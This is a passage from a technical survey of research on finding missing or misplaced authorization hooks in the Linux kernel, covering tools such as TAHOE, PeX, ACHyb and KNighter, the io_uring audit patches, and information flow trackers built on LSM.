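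The researchers compared the results with the hooks that people had placed by hand for SELinux in Linux 2.4.21. They tested 38 of its 149 hooks:

| Type of hook | Hooks tested | Locations in SELinux | Locations with a hook missing | Locations with an extra hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 26 | 40 | 4 | 13 |
| Sockets | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

TAHOE therefore reproduced the required hooks at 48 of the 52 locations, in about 19 minutes on a 1 GHz computer. At about a third of the locations, it also added a hook where SELinux had none. An extra hook can block requests that the policy should allow, but it does not open a security hole. Ganapathy and colleagues attributed the extra hooks to imprecise idioms, which caused TAHOE to list operations that some functions did not perform.

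In three of the four cases, the missing hook was the file-owner hook that had caused trouble in 2002. This hook only saves information for a later decision, so TAHOE found no operation that it authorized. The fourth missing hook checks a process that receives an open file from another process, one of the indirect routes Garfinkel had warned about. TAHOE missed it because the researchers had not written idioms that matched the way the kernel reads, writes and appends in that code.

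That last omission is a problem for the claim that the method ensures correctness "by construction", because TAHOE leaves out a hook without warning if the idiom for it is missing. TAHOE also did not work out which object to pass to a hook, so a person had to. This gap matters because a hook in the right place can still check the wrong file.

The researchers also weakened the comparison by assuming that the hand-placed hooks were free of bugs because others had verified them extensively. If a person had forgotten a hook that TAHOE put in, TAHOE's hook would appear in the table as a mistake. The assumption needed more caution, because Belousov had found the readv flaw in the newer 2.6 kernel just weeks before the paper appeared.

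TAHOE could still be useful after a rewrite. Ganapathy and colleagues expected most idioms to stay valid from one kernel version to the next, because the kernel has a few standard ways of doing things like removing a file. They suggested comparing TAHOE's results with the existing hooks and treating any difference as a possible error, but did not try this in the paper.

### Carrying placements into later versions

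Later work concentrated on server programs, which have the same problem as a kernel when they serve clients who do not trust each other. One example is the X server, which manages on-screen windows for many programs at once. Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy (2012), in *Leveraging "Choice" to Automate Authorization Hook Placement*, describe a tool that does not need a list of sensitive operations. It looks for places where a client's request determines which object the server picks from a collection, or what the server does with that object, and treats these choices as needing authorization.

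A tool that puts a hook at every such place can produce more checks than anyone wants to write rules for. *Producing Hook Placements to Enforce Expected Access Control Policies* (2015) describes how programmers may then remove hooks that they believe are unnecessary. For example, if everyone who may change a window may also read its contents, a program that has passed the check for changing the window doesn't need another check for reading it. But the hook for reading becomes necessary if an administrator writes a policy that lets a program change a window without reading it.

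*Maintaining Authorization Hook Placements Across Program Versions* (Talele, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool, HEIMDAL, that uses such assumptions to reduce the work of checking a new release. HEIMDAL starts with the limits that one version's hooks place on the policies that version can enforce. Programmers can then focus on the places where a later version changes those limits instead of reviewing every hook again. Across several versions of the X server, only a modest number of limits needed review. The result is encouraging, but the paper is two pages long and covers only one program. The method also takes the earlier version's hook placement as its starting point. If that version had already lost a check, as Linux had with readv, comparing it with the next version might show no change.

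### A queue of operations instead of system calls

Regression tests protect existing checks, but a new interface has no earlier version to compare with. Linux 5.1 introduced a large new interface, io_uring, in May 2019.

Jens Axboe wrote io_uring to make input and output faster. A system call takes time because the processor has to switch from the program to the kernel and back. With io_uring, the program and the kernel share a pair of queues in memory. The program puts requests to do things like open a file or send data over the network in one queue, and the kernel puts the results in the other. One system call can submit many requests. The program can also have a kernel thread watch the request queue, so that it doesn't need a system call to submit each batch.

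This is a serious problem for software that watches the system call boundary. A wrapper like Janus decides whether to allow "open" by intercepting the call, but a program that opens a file through io_uring never makes that call. The wrapper can observe the call that sets up the queues and any calls that submit requests, but their arguments don't include the file's name. A seccomp filter has the same limitation. It can block io_uring entirely, but it can't allow some queued operations and refuse others. A wrapper could try to read the queue, but the program can change that memory, which brings back the check-to-use gap.

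LSM's hooks did much better, because they are inside the functions that carry out the operations. In May 2021 Stefan Metzmacher, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, examined the code to find out what io_uring bypassed. He reported that io_uring's operations for connecting, sending and receiving went through the existing socket hooks (Metzmacher, 2021). Its operation for opening files used the same internal function as the ordinary "open" call, so it should have reached the file-opening hook. He asked whether any io_uring operation avoided the checks of the corresponding system call, and said that developers should simply fix any that did.

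The effects on different kinds of watcher, when a program opened a file through io_uring, were therefore quite different:

| Watcher | What it could check or record |
|---|---|
| Wrapper or filter at the system call boundary | The calls that set up or submit the queue, but not the request to open the file |
| Linux's audit log before the 2021 patches | At most the call that submitted the queue, with no entry for the operation itself |
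| LSM hook in the file-opening code | The file, and the permissions under which the kernel was opening it |

Metzmacher's message is good evidence about files and sockets but not about the whole interface, because he did not say he had checked every operation. Richard Guy Briggs, a Red Hat engineer, did not name any operation that skipped an LSM hook in his reply, and the clearest gap was in the audit log.

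### Why the audit log had a gap

Linux's audit system records what users and programs do, and government bodies, hospitals and banks often require such a record. Metzmacher wondered why the audit system needed any changes, since the code that opens files already contained calls to record the file's name.

Briggs (2021) explained that those calls only add details to an audit record. The kernel normally prepares the record when a system call begins and completes it when the call ends. A request submitted through a shared-memory queue has no system call of its own, so the kernel does neither for it. The code confirms this. In the version that Paul Moore, the maintainer of SELinux, set out to change, the functions for recording file names returned immediately if the thread was not in a system call, so the calls to them were in the right place but had no effect.

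Moore (2021) posted a series of nine patches, *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring*, on 21 May 2021 to fix this and to add new LSM hooks. He warned that the patches were still crude, but thought it better not to delay them. The audit patches started a record before each io_uring operation and finished it afterwards. They also enabled the kernel threads that carry out queued work to keep audit records.

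Axboe objected that even a small amount of added overhead could matter, because io_uring sometimes performs millions of operations per second on each processor core. He preferred to log only operations that people would care about, such as opening, creating and deleting files. He doubted that anyone needed a record of a program registering a block of memory, and noted that the older asynchronous calls had never had audit logging.

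Moore thought that most of the operations were relevant to security. He also argued that if developers had to select which operations to log, they would be more likely to add a new one and forget to log it. Developers had already made this sort of mistake with LSM's hooks. He feared that if the two sides could not agree, people building a Linux kernel would have to choose between io_uring and auditing, which he called "awful".

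By 26 May the dispute had narrowed to a few processor instructions. Moore had reduced the overhead of audit logging, when it was present but switched off, to roughly two quick tests per operation. Pavel Begunkov, another io_uring developer, wanted to combine them into one, but Moore said the audit system needed to act both before and after the operation. By September the patches included a compromise that logs operations unless a developer has marked their type as exempt. This is safer than Axboe's proposal because a forgotten mark produces an unnecessary log entry instead of a missing one.

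### Checking whose permissions an operation uses

The new LSM hooks dealt with a different problem. An access check depends on who is making the request as well as on the object, and io_uring makes the requester less obvious. A program can register credentials, which record a user's identity and permissions, with a queue and share that queue with another process. That process can then submit requests that the kernel carries out with the registered credentials.

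The existing hook for opening a file would still run and check the right file, but it would use the permissions of the registered credentials, which might allow more than the submitting process's own. A process may therefore get access that the policy was meant to deny it, even though mediation is complete.

Moore's patches added two hooks. One lets a security module refuse a request to switch credentials, and the other lets it stop a program from starting a kernel thread for its queue. The patches also gave each queue a security label so that a module could control which processes share it. Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi had posted patches earlier the same week that prepared for these labels but left out the access controls.

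The check on credentials is less exact when a kernel thread watches the queue. Without such a thread, a process must submit its requests through a system call, and the module can compare the new credentials with those of that process. When a thread does watch the queue, Moore explained, the module can compare them only with the queue's credentials, so the decision no longer depends on who queued a particular request. This makes it more important to control who can share the queue.

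A hook also does nothing until a security module uses it. The first version of the patches included code for SELinux and Smack, a simpler module. A developer of a third module, AppArmor, was still working on that module's code. The audit support and the hooks reached users in Linux 5.16, in January 2022, more than two and a half years after io_uring.

Moore had trouble finding tests that covered shared queues, registered credentials and kernel threads, and he asked for easy ones when he first posted the patches. He later proposed adding the small program he had used during the work to the audit system's test suite. He described it as a "very basic" test.

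## Searching the whole kernel for missing checks: PeX and its successors

CQUAL and TAHOE relied on people to describe what needed protecting, either by listing sensitive kernel records or by writing idioms for each operation. Later researchers tried to get this information from the kernel's own code. If nearly every function that reads a file first calls the file permission hook, a tool can infer that reading a file requires that hook and report the functions that read files without calling it.

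### Learning the rules from existing code

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2008) built a tool, *AutoISES*, on this idea. Xiaolan Zhang had also led the CQUAL study. The group assumed that most checks in released code are right, as Edwards and colleagues had when they compared checks on a running kernel. But AutoISES analyzes source code instead of a log. The only other inputs it needs are a list of the check functions and a list of the system calls.

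The hard part is recognising the same operation in different places. For example, the kernel has separate functions for read and readv, and a rule that named one wouldn't cover the other. Because both functions use the same data, AutoISES describes an operation as a set of accesses to global variables and to fields in kernel records. Its description of reading or writing a file has 22 accesses, such as reading the file's flags and the size in its inode.

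AutoISES infers the rule for a hook by collecting the accesses that follow each call to the hook and keeping those that follow every call. Suppose the code after one call reads a file's flags and size and updates a counter, while the code after another reads the flags and size and sets a timer. The rule would contain only the reads of the flags and size. Many hooks have just one or two calls, because Linux calls them from code that all file systems share. For these hooks, AutoISES compares what the different file systems do after the call.

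The tool then looks for code that performs a rule's accesses without calling the hook. It reports an error if a program can reach that code through a system call. Otherwise it issues a warning, since the kernel often uses its own records for bookkeeping that needs no permission.

AutoISES inferred 51 rules from Linux, which then had 5 million lines of code, and 33 from the hypervisor Xen. It found eight real violations of these rules, seven of which developers confirmed and fixed. Six were among the eight reports it marked as errors. The other two were among the 28 warnings the researchers examined, out of 293, so there may have been more. One violation was in Linux 2.6.21.5, where the functions that splice data between a file and a pipe (a channel between processes) did not call the file permission hook, the same hook that readv and writev had lost.

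One of AutoISES's two false alarms is debatable. Linux checks permission when a program submits an asynchronous read or write, but not in the later system call that can carry it out. AutoISES reported the later call. The researchers counted the report as false because a program can't make that call without passing the first check. But the permission might change between the two calls. Linux developers acknowledged this but were unlikely to fix it, because the kernel did not try to prevent that kind of violation elsewhere.

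### Following indirect calls

In *PeX*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019) extended the search to two other kinds of check, ordinary file permissions and capabilities. (Their first author is Tong Zhang, not the Zhang of the CQUAL study.) Linux divides the administrator's powers into 38 capabilities, so that a program can have one without the rest. The team ran their tool, PeX, on Linux 4.18.5 with as many optional features as possible switched on. This kernel had 15.8 million lines of code, 247,000 functions and 190 LSM hooks.

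To find paths that skip a check, PeX must determine which functions can call which. An ordinary call in C names the function, but an indirect call takes the function's address from a variable, and the kernel had 115,000 indirect calls. Linux uses them to support many file systems at once. Each file system fills in a standard record with the addresses of its own functions for reading, writing and other operations. When a program writes to a file, the kernel calls the function whose address is in the record's "write" field. That function might belong to the ext4 file system if the file is on a local disk, or to NFS if it is on another machine.

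A simple analysis assumes that an indirect call can reach any function that takes the same types of argument. Reading and writing functions take the same types, so under this assumption a write could call ext4's reading function. The analysis gave an average of 81,000 possible targets for each indirect call.

PeX uses the records to narrow this down. It scans the kernel once and notes which functions each field of each record type can point to. At every indirect call, it identifies the record type and field that the address came from, then looks up the functions it noted for that field. This took less than seven minutes, resolved 92% of the indirect calls and gave an average of 6.2 targets for each. PeX can't follow the other 8%, so it could miss an unchecked path that runs through one of them.

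On a kernel with default options, both methods led to the same 21 errors, but PeX's narrower targets reduced the number of warnings people had to read from the simple method's 1,885 to 1,135. On the full kernel, the simple method reached the 12-hour limit after finding only 19 of the 36 errors that PeX found.

### Pairing checks with the functions they guard

PeX also needs a list of permission checks. The team started with 196 well-known ones: the 190 LSM hooks, three file-permission checks and three capability checks. But kernel programmers often wrap one check in another function. For example, ns_capable, which was on the list, passes its arguments through an intermediate function to security_capable, which makes the decision. PeX traces each listed check inwards to the function that makes the decision, then outwards to other functions that pass their own arguments to it. This added 88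 functions to the list. Without this step, PeX would treat a path checked by has_ns_capability as unchecked, even though has_ns_capability also calls security_capable.

Next, PeX pairs the checks with the functions that seem to need them, using an idea from compiler design. A check dominates a call if the program cannot reach the call without passing through the check. PeX reasons as follows:

If a check *c* dominates at least one call to a function *f*, then *f* probably requires *c*, so any path from a system call to *f* that skips *c* is suspicious.

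PeX infers that a function needs a permission check if a check dominates even one call to it, meaning that every path to that call passes through the check. It can therefore infer a rule for a function that the kernel calls in only two places. This low threshold also produces many wrong rules, because a harmless function, such as one that copies text, may happen to run after a check. PeX discards 1,827 general-purpose library functions for this reason, but about 14,000 candidates remain.

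Finally, PeX works backwards from each candidate to the system calls and examines the paths between them. It reports a missing check if a path has none, an inconsistent check if the path's check differs from the one in the rule, and a redundant check if the path repeats the same check. It leaves out kernel threads because programs can't call them directly. That was reasonable for a kernel from 2018, but Linux gained io_uring in 2019, and some of io_uring's kernel threads carry out programs' requests.

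### Two ways to read a symbolic link

A program normally reads the path stored in a symbolic link through the system call readlinkat. The kernel first calls a hook that checks whether the program may read the link, then calls an internal function, vfs_readlink, to read it. The hook dominates that call, so PeX infers that vfs_readlink requires the hook.

A program can also reach vfs_readlink through ioctl. The kernel first calls a general hook for ioctl and then hands the command to the file system that holds the file. XFS, one of Linux's file systems, has a command for reading a link, and its code called vfs_readlink without the link hook:

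| Route | LSM check before the link is read |
|---|---|
| readlinkat | May this program read this link? |
| ioctl on an XFS file system | May this program send commands to this open file? |

The ioctl hook is broader than the link hook but can't replace it, because the two check different objects. The ioctl hook receives the open file that the program sends the command to, while the command's data identifies the link. SELinux also has separate rules for reading and for ioctl, so a policy can let a program send commands to a file but forbid it to read certain links. On the XFS route, SELinux would check only the ioctl rule, leaving authorization incomplete even though mediation was complete.

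Developers confirmed the error but disagreed about whether it needed a hook. Some thought it was enough that the XFS route required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the most powerful capability. Others wanted the link hook as well. The PeX team agreed with them, because an LSM policy is meant to limit even a compromised process that runs as the administrator. That argument is better, because without a call to the link hook in the XFS function, the policy's rule about links would apply to only one of the two routes. The practical risk was modest, since an attacker already needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and the missing hook alone exposed the path in a link, not the contents of the file it led to.

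### What developers made of PeX's reports

PeX produced 2,088 groups of warnings, one for each function that seemed to need a check. The team read through them and sent kernel developers the 36 that they believed were real errors. The published list gives these outcomes:

| Type of error | Confirmed | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Inconsistent check | 1 | 2 | 3 |
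| Redundant check | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 22 | 36 |

Not all 14 confirmed errors let someone bypass a check, since a redundant check only wastes a little time. Four of the 11 missing checks were in a single source file of eCryptfs, an encrypted file system. Perhaps the most serious was in the random number generator, where a path from the code for input devices could change the kernel's pool of randomness without the required capability. Cryptographic software depends on that pool. Torvalds joined the discussion.

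The list marks 22 reports as ignored, but Zhang and colleagues write in the text that developers declined to fix nine because they thought the errors were not exploitable. Eight of the 22 concerned network connections that the kernel manages for its own use, such as those between machines that share a file system. The same difficulty arose in the 2002 analysis with operations that the kernel starts itself.

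In other cases PeX inferred a rule that nobody intended. It found a hook that was called before an internal function for reading files, and reported that the code for loading programs called this function without the hook. Developers replied that the hook was only for monitoring firmware and kernel modules. The team objected that the hook's name didn't suggest this, that they could find no documentation of it, and that another part of the kernel used the same hook for other files. They had a point about the documentation, but the exchange also shows a weakness in PeX's method of inferring rules from code, since code can show what programmers usually do without showing why.

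Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel*, also found errors in PeX's original list of checks. For a kernel with default options, 14 of the 190 hooks on the list were wrong and eight real ones were missing. Of the other functions that PeX had identified as checks on that kernel, 84% to 90% of each kind were not checks. The new version therefore compiles the list itself. It finds capability and file permission checks by looking for functions that use the kernel's named constants for these permissions, and it finds LSM hooks through the one structure that refers to all of them. This led to nine more reports, for a total of 45, and three more confirmations, for a total of 17. Only one of the three new confirmations was for a plain missing check.

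### ACHyb and the two ways of counting

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to cut false warnings with ACHyb, which combines static analysis with tests on a running kernel. They also looked for misused checks, such as those where the kernel can carry on after a refusal. Their rule was that a privileged function may run only after its check has passed.

ACHyb is stricter than PeX about which functions it counts as privileged. It traces data through the code, rather than treating every function that runs after a check as needing that check. When Hu's team examined 400 functions chosen at random from each tool's list, 83% of ACHyb's were really privileged, compared with 8% of PeX's.

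To save time, ACHyb then examines only the function that makes the privileged call, since kernel functions rarely pass the results of checks to one another. If a path inside that function has no check, ACHyb marks it as suspicious. If the path has a check, ACHyb assumes that the check denied access and tests whether all the conditions along the path could still be true. If they could, the kernel may be making the privileged call despite the denial.

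This produces false alarms when the check is in a function further up the chain. ACHyb therefore adds a test to the kernel just before each suspicious call and runs the kernel under a fuzzer, a program that tries many system calls in varying sequences. It keeps a warning only if the fuzzer reaches the call with the check missing or refused. On Linux 4.18.5, the same version that PeX analysed, this reduced 227 suspicious paths to 76 warnings. However, ACHyb can miss a real flaw if the fuzzer doesn't reach it. Even with carefully chosen starting programs, the fuzzer triggered only a little over 30% of the added tests.

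Hu's team counted 22 of the 76 warnings as real flaws, 19 of them missing checks and three misused ones. They credited PeX with 14 out of 2,088. PeX's own developers had described the same work as 14 out of 36:

| | Reports counted | Flaws counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeX, by its developers' count | 36 | 14 | 39% |
| PeX, by Hu and colleagues' count | 2,088 | 14 | 0.7% |
| ACHyb | 76 | 22 | 29% |

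People read all 2,088 warnings and discarded most of them, leaving 36. Both figures are correct, but 2,088 is more useful to anyone deciding whether to run the tool, because reading the warnings is most of the work. It is also the fairer comparison with ACHyb's 76, which nobody had filtered by hand.

The numbers of real flaws are less comparable. PeX's 14 included only flaws that developers had confirmed. ACHyb's 22 included seven new ones that Hu's team had judged to be real, only two of which developers had confirmed by publication. Without the other five, ACHyb has 17 flaws in 76 warnings, or 22%, still more than 30 times PeX's rate. Hu's team also described all 14 of PeX's flaws as missing checks, but their totals for file permissions, capabilities and LSM hooks match those of PeX's confirmed reports, which included two redundant checks.

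The seven new reports concerned quite different parts of the kernel:

| Part of the kernel | Reported problem | Listed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a network device's settings | Misused capability check | Confirmed |
| Producing random numbers | Missing capability check | Confirmed |
| Joining an IPv6 anycast group | Missing capability check | Ignored |
| Restarting through the system request key | Missing capability check | Ignored |
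| Sending signals | Missing LSM hook | Ignored |
| Creating semaphores | Misused LSM hook | Ignored |
| Naming a core dump | Missing file permission check | Ignored |

Hu and colleagues mark the last five as ignored in their table but write in the text that they were still waiting for an answer, so we can't conclude that developers had examined and rejected them. One of the confirmations is also uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues reported the same missing check in the random number code a year later and listed it as ignored.

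### Operations that nobody checks

AutoISES, PeX and ACHyb all infer their rules from existing checks, so, like Vali, they have no rule for an operation that the kernel never checks. This weakness is easier to overlook in a tool that reads the whole kernel, because reading all the code can seem like examining every operation.

Tan and colleagues gave the example of security_sk_classify_flow, an LSM hook for classifying network traffic. Linux 2.6.11 never called it, so AutoISES could not infer what it was supposed to protect. By Linux 4.18.5 the kernel did call it, and the 2022 version of PeX reported a networking function that did not. PeX could find this only because other kernel code had started calling the hook. Developers ignored the report.

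Hu and colleagues acknowledged that ACHyb cannot detect a privileged function that no known check ever protects. They considered such functions rare, because kernel developers were unlikely to leave one entirely unprotected, especially in recent versions. This is plausible for old, widely reviewed parts of the kernel, but their results can't confirm it because they include only the kinds of flaws that the tools can find. Their assumption is doubtful for new interfaces. Before Moore's patches added a hook for switching credentials in io_uring, a tool that compared io_uring with the rest of the kernel would probably have had no example to learn from.

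PeX has another gap because its rules pair checks with function calls. In the code that sets a process's timer precision, the kernel makes a capability check and then changes the field directly, without calling a function, so PeX has nothing to pair the check with. AutoISES describes operations by the data they use, which suits this case better, but it handles only LSM hooks.

Unlike CQUAL, AutoISES doesn't verify that the object checked is the object used, and neither does PeX, which tests only whether a path passes through the right check. Both would probably have accepted the file-locking code of 2002, in which the hook ran before the lock but might have approved a different file from the one being locked. A correctly placed check can also receive misleading data. *TALISMAN*, by Capobianco, Zhou and colleagues, studied this problem in three Linux security modules.

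### Checkers written by language models

A tool could avoid the blind spot if it also drew rules from a source other than the majority of existing code, such as past repairs. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read a past kernel fix and write a static checker that looks for the same mistake elsewhere.

One of the fixes involved devm_kzalloc, a function that drivers use to request memory. If no memory is available, the function returns a null pointer, which refers to nothing, and the kernel can crash if it uses that pointer. One driver didn't test for a null pointer, and the fix added the test. The model used the fix to write a description of the mistake, then a plan for detecting it, then the code for a checker. The checker marks each pointer from devm_kzalloc as untested, removes the mark when the code tests the pointer, and warns if the code uses a pointer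 that is still marked. The mark is much like CQUAL's "unchecked" qualifier.

KNighter then tests the checker on the code from before and after the fix. The checker must give fewer warnings about the fixed version, which guards against the model having misidentified the mistake. KNighter then runs the checker on the whole kernel, has a model review a sample of the warnings, and revises the checker if too many are false. In this example, the checker gave a false warning because it didn't recognise a test written with one of the kernel's common macros, and the model corrected the checker.

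The finished checker found three new places where the kernel did not test the pointer, one of which was assigned CVE-2024-50103. Smatch, an existing kernel checker, had missed this kind of mistake because it lacked the information that devm_kzalloc could return null. Having a model read all of the kernel's more than 7,000 uses of the function would have been expensive. KNighter uses the model to write and revise a checker, which then runs without the model.

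None of these missing checks was a permission check, and none of the ten bug categories in the main evaluation was about permissions. The approach might also work for permission checks. For instance, a checker written from Belousov's 2005 repair to readv could have searched for other copies of the code without the hook, and perhaps found the 32-bit version months before Viro did. Permission checks are harder, however. A null-pointer test is usually close to the memory request, whereas Tan and colleagues found that the parts of a single protected operation could be as many as 18 function calls apart. Somebody also has to notice and fix the first mistake before a model can learn from it.

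*SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on finding and fixing kernel bugs, groups PeX and KNighter as tools that deal with the kernel's unwritten rules. It finds strong evidence for using language models to produce things like checkers, but little for relying on them to work out a bug's root cause or whether a fix is complete.

A model that reads the kernel directly could in principle recognise that an operation should have a check even if no other code makes one, because it can draw on general knowledge of security. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) examines a version of this, in which coding agents follow written procedures, called skills, to find real vulnerabilities in the kernel's source. It cites earlier findings that models' reasoning about security could vary between runs or change with superficial edits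 to the code. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a regression test still needs to be consistent, and a written checker always gives the same answer for the same code.

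## Hooks placed for access control and used to track information

AutoISES, PeX and ACHyb looked for operations that lacked a permission check. But some Linux security modules use LSM's hooks to track where data goes after a program reads it, and a set of hooks can be good enough for permission checks but not for this tracking.

Suppose a program has permission to read a payroll file and to write to a public web page. Access control considers the two requests separately and allows both, so the program can publish everyone's salary. Information flow control also considers what the program has already done. *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory* (Georget, Jaume et al., 2017) gives the example of a process that may read a secret file or communicate with an unauthorized process, but not both. Ordinary access rules don't record what the process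 has read, so they must either allow both actions, which permits a leak, or forbid at least one from the start.

An information flow tracker records where data came from by attaching labels to everything that can hold data, such as files, pipes, network sockets and process memory. Whenever data moves, the tracker adds the source's labels to the destination. If one program reads a payroll file and sends a few lines through a pipe to another program, the payroll label spreads to the first program, then the pipe, then the second program. A policy can then stop anything with that label from reaching a web page.

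### Why the trackers used LSM

Three such trackers, Laminar and KBlare on ordinary Linux and Weir on Android, are built on LSM. They needed both its hooks and the security fields it adds to the kernel's records. A module can store labels in those fields, as Smalley, Fraser and Vance explain in the kernel documentation *Linux Security Modules: General Security Hooks for Linux*.

The alternative was to change the kernel throughout, which takes a lot of work to maintain. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, an LSM-based system that records provenance, the history of where data came from and what programs did to it. Some of its developers had worked on an earlier system, PASS, which modified 87 of the kernel's existing files. The second version of PASS took more than two years to produce, and they estimated that about a third of the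 effort went into moving it to a newer kernel. CamFlow modified only nine existing files, and its developers had moved it across several kernel versions in a few hours of work.

These trackers depend on the hooks, however. If a system call moves data without calling any hook, the tracker doesn't update the labels, and every later decision about that data may be wrong.

### Checking every path that moves data

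*Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux* (2017), by the same researchers as the paper on concurrent calls, looked for system calls of this kind. Its property is:

> Every path through a system call that moves data without passing an LSM hook is impossible.

In symbols, let *F* be the set of paths that move data, *H* the set that pass a hook and *I* the set that can never run. The property holds for a system call if

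> F \ H ⊆ I

where F \ H means the paths in *F* that are not in *H*.

The researchers called this complete mediation, but their definition is weaker than the one used for access control. Any hook on the path satisfies it, even one that checks the wrong permission or a different object. That makes sense as a first test for a tracker, which can't work unless the kernel calls it.

The analysis ran as a plug-in for the compiler GCC and used GCC's graph of each system call, in which each node is an instruction and each edge leads to an instruction that can run next. Some hooks and data transfers are inside functions that the system call uses, so the researchers had GCC copy the code of those functions into the graph. They analysed GCC's optimised code, which is closer to what the processor runs than the C source that CQUAL read.

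The plug-in traced paths backwards from each instruction that moves data. It discarded a path when it reached a hook. If it reached the start of the call, it tested whether the path could run. For example, suppose a system call runs its hook only if the program asks for at least one byte, and later copies data only under the same condition. The graph contains a path that skips the hook and still copies data, but that path can't run because the number of bytes would have to be both zero and more than zero. The plug-in collected the conditions along each path and used the constraint solver Yices to find contradictions.

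Loops are a problem for this method because a path can go round a loop any number of times. The researchers treated paths as equivalent if they differed only in their trips round loops, and analysed one version without repetition. They also discarded everything the plug-in had worked out about any variable the loop could change, so a path that was still contradictory was impossible however many times the loop ran.

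The method may therefore report an impossible path as possible, but it should not rule out a possible one. Its weakest part is the list of instructions that move data. A program can find LSM hooks by name, but the researchers had to find the data transfers with rules of thumb, such as looking for the point where the checks end or where the kernel takes a lock. If they overlooked a transfer, the analysis would not report the paths to it.

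### What the analysis covered

The researchers applied the method to Linux 4.3. Their published results cover 38 system calls:

| Group of system calls | Analysed | Covered | Partly covered | No hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Splicing | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Network | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Creating processes and running programs | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Message queues | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
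| Memory and debugging | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 31 | 4 | 3 |

The method established the property by itself for 28 of the 31 successful calls, and the other three depend on human judgement. For 17 of the 28, every path that moved data had a hook. For the other 11, including readv and writev, some paths in the graph skipped the hook, but the solver showed that none of them could run. The remaining three calls let one process read, write or debug another's memory. The analysis found possible paths without a hook for these calls, but the researchers judged that the paths didn't really move data.

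The three calls with no hook at all were tee, which copies data from one pipe to another, and the two timed calls for sending and receiving through POSIX message queues. The splice call had hooks for moving data between a file and a pipe, but not between two pipes. AutoISES had found the first route unchecked in an older kernel. The analysis also found a possible path without a hook in vmsplice, which moves data between a pipe and a program's memory, and in each of the two calls that send or receive several network messages at once.

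The pipe-to-pipe gap matters less for access control than for tracking. A process can't splice two pipes unless it already has both open, so an access-control policy may have allowed the system to refuse earlier. But if a tracker misses the transfer, the destination pipe lacks the source's labels, and so does everything that later reads from it.

### The proposed hooks

In July 2016, Georget (2016) posted a patch for the splicing calls. It added the existing file permission hook to vmsplice and created a hook that received both pipes when data was transferred between them. A companion patch by Georget (2016) added two hooks for the timed message queue calls.

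Reviewers on the LSM mailing list asked whether the new hooks were necessary. The kernel could instead call the existing file permission hook once for each pipe and once for each message queue operation, which would work just as well for access control. A tracker would then have to treat spliced data as passing through the process, although splicing moves it directly from one pipe to the other. The process might be labeled as having received data it never received, but the tracker would not lose track of the data.

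They also objected to adding hooks without a use for them. Georget agreed to rework the patches to include an SELinux implementation. The archive still lists both original patches as new and records no merge.

The maintainers' current rules, in the Linux kernel's *Linux Security Module Subsystem*, explicitly require a new hook to have a meaningful implementation in at least one module that is part of the kernel. This is a reasonable way to avoid unused hooks, but it makes it harder for information flow trackers to get the hooks they need, because they are maintained outside the kernel. There has also been little outside demand for these trackers. Liu, Kandikuppa and Bates write that decentralized information flow control, the type that Laminar and Weir use, has had "little-to-no adoption in commodity systems".

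CamFlow therefore carried the changes as a separate patch. CamFlow (2018) released a version for Linux 4.14.10 in January 2018, and CamFlow (2021) released one for Linux 5.15.4 in November 2021, which included further changes. The main kernel had probably not adopted all the hooks, since CamFlow still needed a patch. Users who want CamFlow's coverage have to install a modified kernel.

### Two system calls at the same time

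A tracker can miss a flow even with a hook on every path. *Suivi de flux d'information correct sous Linux* (2017), a French summary of the work, describes the hooks as necessary but not sufficient, because the kernel calls a hook some time before it moves the data.

Suppose one process is reading a file while another writes secret data to it. The reader's hook runs first, when the file has no secret label, so the tracker doesn't label the reader. The writer's hook runs next, and the tracker labels the file. If the kernel then performs the write before the read, the reader receives secret data but remains unlabeled. Both hooks ran on the right file, but the kernel performed the read and write in the opposite order from their hooks.

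Georget and colleagues confirmed the problem in KBlare and Weir. Laminar avoided it by preventing reads and writes from overlapping, but then one slow read from a network file system could hold up all the others. Preventing overlap also conflicts with a common use of pipes, in which a program starts reading from an empty pipe and waits for another program to write to it. Laminar required programs to open pipes in a mode that doesn't wait, whereas KBlare and Weir were meant to run existing programs unchanged.

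Shared memory is even harder to track. Two processes can ask the kernel to share memory between them, and each can then use ordinary processor instructions to read what the other writes. As with later reads of a memory-mapped file, these accesses involve no system call to intercept. The static analysis counted the calls that set up shared memory as covered because they have hooks, but those hooks run only when the sharing is set up.

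Weir did not handle mapped memory, and a comment in Laminar's source code said that something should be done about it. KBlare's design covered shared memory but missed indirect sharing. If process A shares memory with B, and B shares other memory with C, data can pass from A to C through B. The features needed to test this problem were missing or incomplete in the three trackers, so the researchers demonstrated it with a small implementation of KBlare's published design.

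### Treating a flow as a period of time

To fix this, the tracker marks a flow as open when the hook runs and closed when the system call returns. It assumes that data may move at any moment in between, rather than only when the hook runs. A flow through shared memory stays open for as long as the processes share that memory.

The tracker keeps a set of flows that may already have happened and updates it whenever a flow opens or closes:

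> Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ followed by Eₖ\*

Here *Pₖ* is the set of possible past flows after the *k*th event, and *Eₖ* is the set of flows open at that point. The star allows chains of open flows of any length, including zero, which keeps the old flows in the set. If data has already moved from A to B, and the flows from B to C and from C to D are open, the tracker adds A to C and A to D. If the flow from B to C had closed before anything moved from A to B, the tracker would add neither.

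In the earlier example, the flow from the file to the reader is still open when the writer's hook runs, so the tracker finds the chain from the writer through the file to the reader and adds the secret label to all three. The same rule covers indirect sharing between A, B and C.

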